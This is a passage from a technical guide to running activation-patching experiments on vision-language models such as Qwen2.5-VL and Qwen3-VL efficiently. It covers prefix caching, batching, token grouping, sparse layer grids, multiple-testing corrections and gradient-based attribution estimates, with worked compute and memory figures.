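Batching helps little with full runs of this size, but it helps more with prefix reuse. For about a quarter of the image tokens, fewer than 295 tokens remain after the patch, so reading the model's weights takes longer than doing the arithmetic at the H100's peak speed. Without batching, a program could cut the arithmetic to a quarter but reduce its running time by much less.

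Copies in a batch need the same shape, so the simplest arrangement is to patch one layer and one row of the image at a time. Each batch has 32 copies, each with a different token of the row replaced, and every copy is recomputed from the row's first token. Some copies therefore recompute a few tokens that didn't change, which raises the average number recomputed from 547.5 to 563, or 3%. The layer sweep then takes 896 batches instead of 28,672 separate runs.

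All 32 copies read the same cached prefix, though a library may duplicate it for each copy. The duplicates take at most about 2 GB here but 30 GB with the largest image, where the easy solution is to use smaller batches.

Batching patched runs uses the GPU more fully but doesn't change the FLOP count. It can alter the last digits of the results, because a GPU may use a different algorithm for a different batch shape. Including one unpatched copy in each batch gives a baseline with the same rounding, and with batches of 32 this adds about 3% to the FLOP count.

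### Computing only the logits that the metric uses

Restricting the output layer to the last token saves a larger share of the arithmetic once the runs are shortened. Calculating logits at every position adds 17% to the arithmetic of a shortened run, compared with 8% for a full one, because a shortened run has half as many tokens but needs only a quarter of the other arithmetic.

For a single-token answer, the program can multiply the last token's final vector by only two rows of the output matrix, those for "red" and "green". This gives the exact logit difference, which equals the difference in log-probability because the normalising term is the same for both answers and cancels.

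This cancellation fails for answers of several tokens, such as the bar values that Niu and colleagues scored, because the two candidates create different contexts after the first token. The program then needs all the logits at each answer position. It can still process the patched prompt once, cache the keys and values, and reuse them to run each candidate's few tokens.

### The list-planning study

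Gandikota and colleagues used several of these savings in their November 2026 study of how Qwen3-VL-8B selects what to name next in an image. In the task with letters inside shapes, a strip of four panels measures 1,536 by 384 pixels and becomes 576 image tokens. The prompt has 602 tokens, with 4 before the image and 22 after it.

They encoded each image once and stored the keys and values of every token up to the last image token. Each patched run then processed only the 22 text tokens, 3.7% of the prompt, and they batched several patched copies of the same run. Without a patch, the shortened pass gave letter scores within 0.00007 of those from an ordinary pass. Running the model in 32-bit precision helps explain the close match.

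Their search patched all 1,152 heads on 200 "discovery" pairs in both directions, which doubles the 230,400 runs counted earlier to 460,800. At the H100's peak 32-bit rate, the FLOP formula gives about 16 hours per search with full runs and about 36 minutes with shortened ones. Batching matters here too, because one run of 22 tokens needs 5 milliseconds of arithmetic at that rate but 8 milliseconds to read the 32-bit weights.

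The shortened pass still went through all 36 layers. Restarting at the patched layer would have halved the remaining computation, but with runs this short, simpler code may well be worth the extra half hour or so.

The search ranks the heads, and the researchers then chose how many to keep. They patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together on 100 separate validation pairs, and usually took the smallest number that changed the answer as predicted in at least 80% of cases. They reported results only on 500 further pairs. Using separate pairs guards against picking heads that did well on the discovery pairs by chance. For one search, the validation and final tests on new images, with random heads as a control, take roughly 3,600 runs, less than 1% of the discovery runs.

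The search selected 16 heads that match the named shape to its panel. Patching their outputs together changed the answer to the predicted letter in 85.9% of held-out cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers.

A sweep over image tokens would save much less than the study's 27-fold. Every patch in the study is applied at a text token that comes after all 576 image tokens, so the image tokens' cached keys and values remain valid. Patching an image token changes its own keys and values in later layers, and those of every image token after it. On average the program would have to recompute 310.5 of the 602 tokens, or 52%, and only the last image token would come close to the study's 3.7%.

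The researchers tested information stored at the image tokens while keeping the runs short. They let a chosen head at a text token read the image keys or values from the other run, while everything else read the original ones. This measures what that head takes directly from the image. It misses any influence that first passes from one image token to another, so it can't replace a sweep over the image tokens, but it takes far less compute when only the direct route matters.

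### Testing the shortcuts

Errors in these shortcuts rarely stop the program. The sweep still produces a complete map, but the effects in it are wrong, so every sweep should start with a few tests.

The most important check is to restart without a patch. The program loads the green run's stored results at several layers and positions, computes the rest, and compares the logits with those of the ordinary green run. Wrong position numbers, a wrong mask or a missing piece of the cache will show up as a difference. A difference of around 0.0001 is reasonable in 32-bit precision, and Zhang's 0.02 is a rough guide for 16-bit. In the mug example, the two ordinary runs differ by 10 points in logit difference, so an error of 0.02 changes the recovery R by 0.002, and effects of that size or smaller can't be distinguished from numerical error.

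The test is worth repeating after the first hundred or so patched runs, because a cache that grows by mistake will pass at first and fail only later.

Another test is to patch the output of the last layer at an image token. The effect must be zero, because there is no later layer where another token could read the changed vector, and the answer comes only from the last token's vector. A nonzero effect usually means that the program patched the layer's input instead of its output, or patched the wrong token. Since the effect is known to be zero at 1,024 of the sweep's 28,672 sites, the sweep can skip them.

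Both tests would also pass if the program never applied any patches. Self-patching, which puts a run's own activation back, has the same weakness, although it does test the code that records and writes activations. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, use it to check that their changes reach the model as specified. The program also needs a test with a known large effect. Replacing the residual stream at every token after one layer of Qwen2.5-VL should turn the green run into the red one and give an R of 1. Replacing only the last token's vector after the final layer should also give an R of 1.

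Finally, the program should run about 20 random sites once with all the shortcuts and once as a full pass with a simple hook. This takes about a second and tests the shortcuts together, as the sweep will use them.

### Qwen3-VL adds image features at several layers

In Qwen2.5-VL, the image enters the language model only at the input. Du and colleagues describe how Qwen3-VL also uses a design called DeepStack, which takes three additional sets of features from intermediate layers of the vision encoder and adds them to the outputs of the first three language-model layers. Each set has one vector per image token.

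Caching the encoder's output therefore means keeping four sets of vectors instead of one. A run restarted after layer 1 still has to add the features for layers 2 and 3 at the right points. A run that starts partway through the image needs only the features for the remaining image tokens. The language model in Transformers takes these features and their positions as separate arguments, `deepstack_visual_embeds` and `visual_pos_masks`.

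The program also has to be consistent about whether a stored vector already includes the features. The code on vLLM's *qwen3 vl* page adds them after the layer has finished, so a hook on the layer would record the vector without them. If the program patches that vector from the red photograph into the green run, the model then adds the green photograph's features to it. Recording the vector after the addition avoids this mixture. Either way, replacing the residual stream at every token won't give an R of exactly 1 until all three sets of features have been added.

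Forgetting the extra features may leave most answers unchanged, so the mistake is hard to notice. Du and colleagues recoloured an object in photographs and used the new version's features at only some of the entry points. Changing the features at the input altered 65 to 74% of the 8B and 32B models' answers about the object's colour, while changing the three later sets altered none. The later sets did affect answers about striped shapes. When their stripe direction differed from the input's, the 32B model's answers matched the later sets in 20% of cases, and in 81% when the input was slightly blurred. The test that restarts the model without a patch should therefore compare logits as well as answers.

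Gandikota and colleagues avoided the problem because their cached prefix contained the whole image. The extra features had already affected the cached keys and values, and the model doesn't add these features at text tokens.

### Qwen3.5 replaces most of the KV cache with a running state

The Hugging Face configuration file for the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 lists no DeepStack layers, so the image enters only at the input. But just 8 of the model's 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which use a form of linear attention. Qwen's model card describes the pattern as three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one ordinary attention layer, repeated eight times.

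A linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size matrix for each head, called the recurrent state, and updates it at every token instead of storing keys and values for each one. *Beyond K/V Caches* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that these layers also keep the last few inputs for a small convolution, which combines neighbouring tokens.

Layer restart works as before, and tokens before the patch still don't change. Recovering the state just before the patched token is harder. With a KV cache, the program drops the later entries. A recurrent state already includes information from the later tokens, and truncating the attention layers' KV cache doesn't restore the earlier state. According to LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026), which describes caching in the model-serving program SGLang, a recurrent state is valid only at the exact point where the program saved it. SGLang copies a saved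 state before using it, because processing the next tokens would overwrite the original.

The program therefore has to save snapshots during the ordinary run. In Qwen3.5-9B, each linear layer has 32 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers in 32-bit precision, so a snapshot of the 24 linear layers takes 50 MB, about 1,500 times as much as the keys and values of one token. An 896-by-896 image has 784 tokens in this model, so saving a snapshot before every token would take 39 GB. Saving a snapshot only at the start of each of the 28 rows takes 1.4 GB and suits the batches described above, which also start at the beginning of a row.

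A snapshot should include the convolution history too. Cai and colleagues erased only this history in Qwen3.5-9B and let the model continue. The model soon overwrote the erased entries, but the error had already entered the recurrent state and kept affecting the output. After four tokens, restoring the recurrent state left about a tenth as much error at the eighth token as restoring the history did.

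Snapshots can also be used as patches. In Qwen3.5-4B, *Just MLPs* (2026) reset the recurrent state after the image to its value from before the image, which removed what the linear layers had stored about the picture.

Older versions of Transformers contain a bug that breaks prefix reuse on these models. According to Transformers' *[Qwen3.5] Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward*, the code for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next used the saved state only when processing a single new token. With several new tokens, the linear layers silently started again from zero. A patched run nearly always has several new tokens, so its results would be wrong. The fix includes a test that processes the same token alone and as the first of several, and checks that the outputs agree. An unpatched restart would also catch the bug.

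The same care applies to newer Qwen models. Qwen3.8 has 69 linear-attention layers and 23 ordinary attention layers, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026). *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes the same three-to-one ratio.

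## Patching fewer sites: token groups, regions, sparse layers and smaller images

The shortcuts described so far reduce a layer sweep of the running example to about 4 minutes per prompt pair and a head sweep to about 2 hours, without changing the measured effects. Studies often need hundreds of pairs, so most researchers also patch fewer sites. This can save far more compute, but it always loses some information.

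The table compares the options for patching the residual stream of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 896-by-896 image. The times assume full runs at 400 TFLOP per second, without the earlier shortcuts.

| What the sweep covers | Patched runs per pair | GPU time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image token, all 28 layers | 28,672 | 17 minutes | Effects that need several tokens at once |
| Every image token, 8 layers | 8,192 | 4.8 minutes | Changes between the tested layers |
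| Every image token of a 448 × 448 copy | 7,168 | 1.2 minutes | Small details in the image |
| 64 regions, then the best four token by token | 3,584 | 2.1 minutes | Effects in regions with low scores |
| Seven categories of tokens | 196 | 7 seconds | Which tokens in a category matter |
| Image tokens, question tokens and last token | 84 | 3 seconds | Where in the image the effect comes from |
| Last token only | 28 | 1 second | Information that is still at other tokens |

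### Token groups

Group patching replaces the activations of many tokens in a single run. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) used it in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* to study how LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat recognise objects. They asked the models whether a named object was in a photograph, added noise to the photograph, and then restored the clean activations of one group of tokens at a time. Three of the seven groups divide the image into the tokens before, over and after the object. The other four divide the text into its opening words, the object's name, the later words and the last token.

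They patched three components (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream) in each of 32 layers. This takes 7 × 3 × 32 = 672 runs per image, or 336,000 per model for their 500 images if each image had one question. Patching LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens one at a time would take 55,296 runs per image, 82 times as many. At 400 TFLOP per second and with 50 text tokens, the grouped sweep over all 500 images takes about 1.9 GPU hours and the single-token sweep about 157.

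The grouped sweep was enough to follow information through the model. Restoring the image tokens' residual stream helped mainly in the first ten or so layers, while restoring the last token's residual stream helped from about layer 18. Restoring attention outputs had a particularly strong effect at the last token in the middle layers.

The results can't show which of the object's tokens mattered, or whether a few of them produced the whole effect. The groups also differ in size, so a background group with 300 tokens could have a larger effect than an object group with 20 just because it is larger. Patching random groups of the same size would show how much of an effect comes from size alone. Five such groups add only 140 runs per pair in the running example.

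Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, patched three groups of tokens: all image tokens, all words of the question, and the last token. This sweep takes three runs per layer, however large the image is. They used matched images. For questions about left and right, they made the second image by mirroring the first, which guarantees that both have the same token grid.

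In Qwen3-VL-4B, the task determined whether the last token read the answer directly from the image tokens or through the question's tokens. Replacing the question's tokens in every layer with those from a run on another image made the image and the question carry conflicting information. When the model had to name an object in a natural photograph, its answer followed the image in 97% of cases. When it had to give the position of one object relative to another, its answer followed the question's tokens in 91% of cases. For questions about where a single object was in the picture, the last token read the answer directly from the image tokens in simple drawings, but mostly through the question's tokens in photographs.

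For an object-naming question, patching the question's tokens had a substantial effect only when the question listed the permitted answers. Rewording the questions made no such difference. A group sweep therefore needs the same task and answer format as the detailed sweep that follows it.

Their results are also a reason to be careful with noise. When they replaced the whole image with noise and patched in the question's tokens from a run on the original photograph, the model named the right object in 82% of cases, even though patching the same tokens had almost no effect with matched images. The question's tokens contained enough information to answer, but the model normally relied on the image. Salazar and colleagues conclude that corrupting the image can activate a fallback route. This could also affect the study by Li and colleagues.

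### Why a group's effect is not the sum of its tokens' effects

Suppose the red and green photographs of the mug differ at only two image tokens, A and B. As before, the logit difference D is −4 in the green run and 6 in the red run. The table shows D and the recovery R for two imaginary models.

| Tokens replaced with their "red" versions | Model with redundant tokens | Model that needs both tokens |
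|---|---|---|
| Neither | D = −4, R = 0 | D = −4, R = 0 |
| A only | D = 4, R = 0.8 | D = −3, R = 0.1 |
| B only | D = 4, R = 0.8 | D = −3, R = 0.1 |
| Both | D = 6, R = 1 | D = 6, R = 1 |

The joint effect is 1 in both models, but the separate effects add up to 1.6 in the first and 0.2 in the second. In a single-token map of the second model, neither token would seem to matter much.

Patching in the other direction reverses the pattern. If the program copies the "green" version of A into the red run, D falls from 6 to 4 in the first model and from 6 to −3 in the second. The redundant tokens now look unimportant and the jointly needed ones look essential, so sweeping in both directions can reveal either kind of pair.

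Patching one token at a time fails when the information is spread over many tokens. If 50 tokens carry "red" and the model needs any 25 of them, corrupting one token in a clean run or restoring one in a corrupted run changes nothing. Only patching a group of tokens together can reveal the effect.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed models objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and patched in activations from photographs of the same objects in their usual colours. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing the image-token activations at one layer switched 57 of 100 answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. Replacing the text-token activations switched none, but replacing both switched 82. At least 25 answers therefore changed only when both groups were replaced.

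Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, found redundancy between the same two groups. They blurred images, darkened them or added noise until the model answered wrongly, then restored the clean activations. In early layers, only restoring the image tokens could repair the answer, and in late layers, only restoring the text tokens could. In a band of layers between these, restoring either group alone repaired at least half of the answers. The band was 1.3 layers wide in LLaVA-1.5, 1.8 in Qwen2-VL and 4.4 in Gemma 4 12B.

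Attention heads can be redundant in the same way. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) switched off 21 heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B together and changed 68% of the answers that relied on general knowledge. Switching off the most influential single head changed only 9%. In 85.5% of the examples where switching off the whole group changed the answer, no single head was enough to change it.

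### The last token only

Patching only the last token takes the same number of runs for any image size. This let Lietzow and colleagues test all 784 heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in both directions on 212 usable examples, which comes to about 332,000 runs. Doing the same at every image token of an 896-by-896 image would take 340 million runs.

Researchers disagree about whether patching only the last token is a good choice for vision-language models, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that it isn't. In nine models, replacing the last token's residual stream left 90 to 98% of answers unchanged, and at most 1% switched from the colour in the picture to the object's usual colour. Replacing the image tokens instead switched 51 to 84%, depending on the model. Replacing every token switched 60 to 84%, but this doesn't help to locate the information, because once the whole residual stream comes from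 the yellow banana, the rest of the run is the same as the yellow banana's run.

Lietzow and colleagues used the same collection of recoloured objects and found strong effects at the last token. One likely reason is that, unlike the other study, they kept the image fixed and changed the question from "What color is this strawberry here?" to "What color is a strawberry usually?" In Qwen2.5-VL, a pair like this leaves the activations at the image tokens unchanged, so the runs differ only in the text, and by the later layers much of that difference has reached the last token.

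Nooralahzadeh's team kept the question fixed and changed the image, so their runs first differ at the image tokens. If the program patches only the last token halfway through the model, later layers can still retrieve "blue" from the image tokens and restore the original answer.

The contrast may not explain the whole disagreement. As a check, Lietzow and colleagues also changed the image while keeping the question fixed, and last-token patches still took effect in the second half of each model. The choice of layer probably matters too. Nooralahzadeh's team patched each model at one layer, near the point where the last token's vector first favours the colour in the picture. That point averaged between 36 and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. In the check by Lietzow's team, most of the effect appeared in a window of 7 to 16 layers that began 52 to 76% of the way through.

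Patching the last token after the final layer always reproduces the other run's answer, so a last-token patch that has no effect at an earlier layer shows only that the layer was too early for that comparison. Patching the last token at each of the 28 layers, instead of choosing one, takes 28 runs, and patching all image tokens as a group at each layer takes another 28. Together, the two sweeps show roughly which layers the information leaves the image tokens at and which layers it reaches the last token at.

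A study that patches only the last token can't show which image tokens supplied the information or how they got it. Lietzow and colleagues say their method may underestimate components that act earlier in the sequence.

### Sparse layer grids

Patching the residual stream at neighbouring layers often gives similar results, because each layer adds to the vector it receives. A sweep can therefore test some layers and interpolate between them. Testing 8 of 28 layers reduces the number of runs by a factor of 3.5.

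Bhutani and colleagues tested eight layers in each of seven models to find the depth at which restoring all the image tokens stops repairing the answer. They defined this as the point where recovery falls below half of its starting value. For example, if recovery is 80% of that value at layer 10 and 40% at layer 14, a straight line between the two points crosses 50% at layer 13.

They then tested every layer around the crossing to check the estimates. In six of the seven models, the average crossing moved by less than one layer, and in Qwen2-VL it moved by 0.1. In Gemma 4 12B it moved by 2.2 layers, from 28.6 to 26.4. The sparse grid for Gemma had no points between layers 24 and 36, so the estimate relied on linear interpolation across those 12 layers. A second pass that tests the layers around an apparent crossing corrects such errors with a few extra runs.

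Interpolation is much less reliable for attention outputs, MLP outputs and single heads, because each belongs to one layer and the next layer may do something entirely different. If a head in layer 17 moves information about the mug's colour to the answer, testing only the heads in layers 14 and 20 won't find it.

The best position for the grid also depends on the task. In Qwen2-VL, Bhutani and colleagues found that image tokens lost most of their ability to repair answers by about layer 14 of 28. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues could still change more than half of the same model's answers through the image tokens about two thirds of the way through its layers. Bhutani's team used multiple-choice questions, while Nooralahzadeh's asked directly for a colour. Listing the choices may have moved the information into the text earlier, as it did in Salazar and colleagues' experiments.

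Patching all image tokens together can help identify which layers to sweep token by token. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models* (Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) replaced the attention and MLP computations at all image tokens with average values, adding one layer at a time from the bottom of the model and then from the top. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy fell most when the replaced layers reached roughly layers 14 to 21. With 36 layers, two directions and 100 test examples, this search takes 7,200 runs per benchmark. Restricting a token-by-token sweep of the 896-by-896 image to those eight layers would reduce the number of runs per pair from 36,864 to 8,192.

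This search finds the layers that compute something new about the image. The image tokens may still matter in the other layers, because the residual stream carries their contents through. To find out when the model stops using the image tokens, a researcher can patch the residual stream instead.

### From regions to single tokens

A coarse-to-fine search patches regions of the image first, then smaller areas within the most promising regions. In the running example, the grid of 32 by 32 image tokens divides into 64 regions of 4 by 4 tokens. Each region covers 112 by 112 pixels.

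Patching the 64 regions at 28 layers takes 1,792 runs. The program then selects the four regions with the largest effects and patches their 64 tokens one at a time, which takes another 1,792. The total of 3,584 is an eighth of the 28,672 runs in the exhaustive sweep. The program can choose the four regions separately at each layer without changing this count. A head sweep shrinks by the same factor, from 802,816 runs to 100,352, which reduces the time from 7.9 hours to about 1.

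The best region size depends on how many regions the program will open. With T image tokens, g tokens per region and b opened regions,

runs per layer = T / g + b × g

The search takes the fewest runs when g is the square root of T / b. For 1,024 tokens and four opened regions, g is 16, the size used here. The saving grows with the number of image tokens. At 16,384 tokens, still with four opened regions, the best size is 64 tokens per region, and the search takes 512 runs per layer, 1/32 as many as an exhaustive search.

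The search can miss important tokens when a region's score doesn't reflect their individual or joint effects. One token may push the answer towards "red" and its neighbour towards "green", so the region's total is close to zero. Two tokens that matter only together may also lie in different regions. Ranking regions by the absolute size of their effect avoids discarding regions that push towards "green", but doesn't help when the effects within a region cancel.

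The program can repeat the coarse pass with the grid shifted by two tokens in each direction, so that an object on the border between regions falls inside one. It can also patch each token in four randomly chosen regions as well as the best four, which brings the total to 5,376 runs, still less than a fifth of the exhaustive sweep. The random regions give an estimate of what the search is missing. If they contain tokens with effects as large as those in the selected regions, the coarse scores are a poor guide to which regions matter.

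Examining individual tokens within regions is worthwhile when only a few tokens matter. Bhutani and colleagues ranked tokens with a gradient estimate and restored them from highest to lowest. In the four models with a vision encoder, restoring the top 12 to 23 encoder tokens repaired half as many answers as restoring all of them. Random selections needed about 4 to 15 times as many tokens to repair the same number.

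### Choosing tokens by the object's position

Patching only the tokens that cover the object in the question takes fewer runs. If the mug takes up 6 by 6 tokens, a sweep over those 36 takes 1,008 runs instead of 28,672. This works only if the information about the mug stays in those tokens.

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) tested this assumption inside vision encoders. They corrupted an image, restored one token at one layer, and measured how much of the original output came back. They compared each token's effect with how much its square overlapped a box drawn around the object. In CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, the correlation between effect and overlap was 0.062 over 100 samples. In one example, restoring a single token recovered 72% of the lost score, although its square barely overlapped the box.

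The correlations were also close to zero in the larger vision-language models, with averages between −0.02 and 0.09. These results are preliminary. Kumar S and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times for most of the larger models, but only six times for InternVL and once for SmolVLM. Repeating runs shows how much the random corruption affects the results, but it can't replace testing a larger variety of images.

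Their measure of overlap also makes a high correlation difficult to reach. They divided the area shared by the token and the box by the total area the two cover. A token entirely inside a box of 100 tokens scores only 0.01, while one inside a box of four tokens scores 0.25. Pooling images with large and small objects therefore weakens the correlation, even if the tokens that have an effect are inside the boxes. The correlation is also limited within a single image. If 10 of 1,024 tokens have equal effects and all 10 are inside a box of 100 tokens, the correlation is still only 0.30, because the other 90 tokens in the box have no effect. The reported 0.062 is well below that, but it doesn't prove that objects and effects are unrelated.

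Evidence from the language model is more favourable to object boxes. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, replaced groups of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens with an average token before they entered the language model. Replacing the tokens over an object, 12.6 on average, made the model leave the object out of 33% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Adding a ring of neighbours one token wide raised this to 72%, and a second ring raised it to 77%. Replacing random groups of similar size had less effect, so the result isn't explained just by more tokens doing more damage.

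Neo and colleagues used only images with a small object that the model could no longer identify once they masked it. This selection favours images where the information is near the object. Their results also concern groups of tokens, whereas Kumar S and colleagues restored single tokens inside the encoder, so both findings can be correct.

For a sweep of the language model, an object box is a reasonable starting point if it includes a margin and is compared with tokens outside it. Adding two tokens on every side expands the mug's box from 36 tokens to 100. With another 100 random tokens from elsewhere in the image, the layer sweep takes 5,600 runs, about a fifth of the exhaustive number. If patching the random tokens has effects similar in size to patching those in the box, the box was a bad choice. Without this comparison, a researcher could wrongly conclude that only tokens inside the box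 have effects.

### Smaller images

Shrinking the 896-by-896 image to 448 by 448 reduces its image tokens from 1,024 to 256. The layer sweep then takes 7,168 runs of about 10 milliseconds each, or 1.2 minutes instead of 17.

Researchers often limit image size for practical reasons. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues capped their images at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which gives Qwen2-VL at most 1,369 image tokens. Bhutani and colleagues used one view or tile per image, with a median of 132 tokens per image in Qwen2-VL.

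Shrinking the image may erase a small label or a thin line on a chart, because each token in the 448-by-448 copy covers 56 by 56 pixels of the original. Before the sweep begins, the model should answer correctly for both images of a pair at the reduced size. Checking this takes two runs per pair.

The model should still answer correctly on the smaller images, and the difference in D between the two ordinary runs should stay large because it is the denominator of R. If shrinking the mug photographs reduces that difference from 10 points to 2, any numerical error in D has five times the effect on R. The program can test several sizes and use the smallest one that preserves the answers and most of the difference.

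Dropping the pairs that fail this test tends to leave those with large, distinct objects, so the results may not apply to small ones. Reporting how many pairs failed at each object size lets readers judge how serious this is.

Cropping is an alternative when the question concerns one object. A 448-by-448 crop around the mug has the same 256 tokens as the shrunken photograph but keeps the original detail. The crop removes the surroundings, so patching it can't show whether the model uses the rest of the scene.

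A researcher can also find candidate sites in the small image and test them in the large one. Each token in the 16-by-16 grid corresponds to a block of four tokens in the 32-by-32 grid, so testing the 50 best sites adds 200 runs, or about 7 seconds per pair.

### False positives among 28,672 sites

Ranking thousands of sites and reporting the largest effects will turn up some that are large only by chance. Repeating a patched run on the same pair gives essentially the same result, so the randomness comes from the choice of prompt pairs. A site may have a large average effect on 25 pairs and none on the next 25.

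If no site had a real average effect, testing each site at the usual 5% level would still select about 1,434 of the 28,672 sites, or about 40,000 of the 802,816 in a head sweep.

Chance also makes the largest averages bigger than a researcher might expect. Suppose the effect at each site varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 pairs, the standard error of the average is 0.02, so chance alone would rarely produce an average above 0.04 at a single site. But the largest of 28,672 independent averages would typically be about 4.1 standard errors from zero, or 0.08. With 100 pairs, it would be about 0.04.

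The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. A site's effect then has to be about 4.8 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and further when there are few pairs. This is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring tokens and layers often have similar effects, so their tests aren't fully independent.

A sign-flip test takes these similarities into account and needs no more model runs. For each pair, the program reverses the sign of the whole saved map of effects with a probability of one half. It then averages the maps and records the largest absolute value in the average. It repeats these steps a thousand times, flipping the signs at random each time. An effect in the average of the original maps counts as significant if its absolute value exceeds 95% of the recorded values. The test assumes that positive and negative effects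 are equally likely at a site that doesn't matter.

The most convincing check is to test the selected sites on new pairs, as the list-planning study did. Testing 50 sites on 100 new pairs takes 5,000 patched runs, or about 3 minutes. It also gives a fairer estimate of the size of each effect, since top-ranked sites usually rank high partly by luck.

The work on conflicting colours shows why selection needs this kind of confirmation. Lietzow and colleagues combined each head's effects in the two patching directions into one score and selected the heads more than two standard deviations from the centre. This rule selected 29 of 784 heads (3.7%) in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But it would select about 4.6% of heads if the scores were normally distributed noise, so selecting so few heads isn't evidence that only a few matter.

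Their later tests are much stronger evidence. They switched the heads off, and also repeated the selection on a second set of images with other kinds of conflict, such as a snowplough clearing sand. They selected 19 of the 21 heads that had promoted the patched-in answer in the first set again, although only 33 examples were usable for this model.

Chowdhury and colleagues computed the average activations on 100 examples, used another 100 to choose which layers to replace, and measured accuracy on a held-out test set. When they allowed a 3% loss of accuracy during selection, the models lost about 6% on the test sets. Some of the extra loss may come from choosing the layers on only 100 examples, and some probably comes from testing the early and late layers separately but then replacing both sets together.

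## Gradient estimates as a first screen

Patching fewer sites means choosing which ones to skip before knowing their effects. Attribution patching helps by using gradients to estimate the effect of every possible patch, which takes less than a second for the running example. Individual estimates can be badly wrong, so researchers mostly use them to choose which sites to actually patch.

### How one backward pass scores every site

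A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. Here the output is D, the logit difference between "red" and "green", and the inputs are the numbers in one activation. If a site's vector is a_green in the green run and a_red in the red run, patching it changes D by approximately

estimated effect = (gradient of D at a_green) · (a_red − a_green)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The estimate assumes that D changes at a constant rate from the green activation to the red one. Dividing the estimate by the 10-point gap between the two ordinary runs gives an estimate of the recovery R.

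The gradients come from a backward pass, a procedure used to train neural networks. It starts at D and works back through the layers, so it has to calculate the gradient at layer 28 before the one at layer 27, and so on. One backward pass therefore gives the gradient at every layer, attention head and token. The program also needs a forward pass on each photograph to record the two sets of activations.

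Gradient estimates take two forward passes and one backward pass. In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the total is about four forward passes, or 57 TFLOP, which takes 0.14 seconds at 400 TFLOP per second. This one computation scores every site in both the layer sweep and the head sweep, which would take 28,672 and 802,816 patched runs to test exhaustively. About half of the backward arithmetic in training computes gradients for the weights, which patching doesn't use, so freezing the weights brings the total closer to three forward passes.

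| Sites | Exact sweep, full runs | Gradient estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, 896 × 896 image | 17 minutes | 0.14 seconds |
| All heads, 896 × 896 image | 7.9 hours | the same passes |
| All layers, 16,384 image tokens | 86 hours | 2.7 seconds |
| All heads, 16,384 image tokens | 2,400 hours | the same passes |
| Vision encoder layers, 896 × 896 image | 1.8 hours | 0.2 seconds |

Gradient estimates are especially useful in the vision encoder, where reusing results from the ordinary runs saves little compute. A second backward pass, through the red run, estimates the effects of patching in the other direction. For the study of 100 prompt pairs in both directions, the estimates would take about 21 seconds of GPU time, compared with 1,759 GPU hours for exact runs on every component type and head.

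The metric must have a usable gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that the method fails with KL divergence, which measures how far the patched run's output probabilities are from those of the unpatched run. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every estimate would be zero. The logit difference doesn't have this problem.

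### A good estimate and a bad one

Suppose a site holds just two numbers, x and y, and the rest of the model turns them into

D = 2x − y + 0.1x² − 4.1

In the green run x is 1 and y is 2, so D is −4. In the red run x is 2 and y is 1. The gradient at the green values is 2.2 for x and −1 for y, and going from green to red changes x by 1 and y by −1. The estimated effect is therefore 2.2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3.2. An exact patch raises D by 3.3, from −4 to −0.7, so the estimate is about 3% too low. The error comes from the x² term, which makes D rise slightly faster as x grows.

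The bad case can occur in an attention head that splits its attention between two image tokens, one on the mug and one on the table. D rises by 10 points if the head attends only to the mug. In the green run, the scores going into the softmax are 0 for the mug and 8 for the table, so the mug gets an attention weight of 0.0003. Patching the mug token's key raises its score to 12 and its weight to 0.98, so the exact effect on D is 9.8 points.

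The gradient estimate misses almost all of this effect. The softmax is almost flat at a score of 0, and at that slope, raising the score by 1 point would add only about 0.0034 to D. Multiplying by 12 gives an estimated effect of 0.04 points, about 240 times too small. Ranking by this estimate would put the most important key in the image among the irrelevant ones.

Starting from the red run helps in this example. The mug's weight there is 0.98, the softmax is less flat, and the estimated effect of patching in the "green" key is −2.1 points. The exact effect is −9.8, so the estimate is still far off, but it is large enough to put the site on a shortlist. This is a good reason to compute the estimates in both directions, even for a study that will patch in only one.

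### Memory for the backward pass

A backward pass uses many of each layer's intermediate results again, so the program has to keep them or recompute them.

With frozen weights and fused attention, each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B keeps three wide MLP activations, 32-bit inputs for two normalisation steps, and the attention block's queries, keys, values and outputs. These take about 159 KB per token per layer, or 4.4 MB per token for the whole language model. The table's estimates use these figures, but actual programs may keep more.

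| Item | 896 × 896 image | 16,384 image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16.6 GB | 16.6 GB |
| Red run's residual-stream cache | 0.2 GB | 3.3 GB |
| Backward pass, keeping everything | 4.8 GB | 73 GB |
| Backward pass, with checkpointing | 0.5 GB | 8 GB |
| Total without checkpointing | 22 GB | 93 GB |
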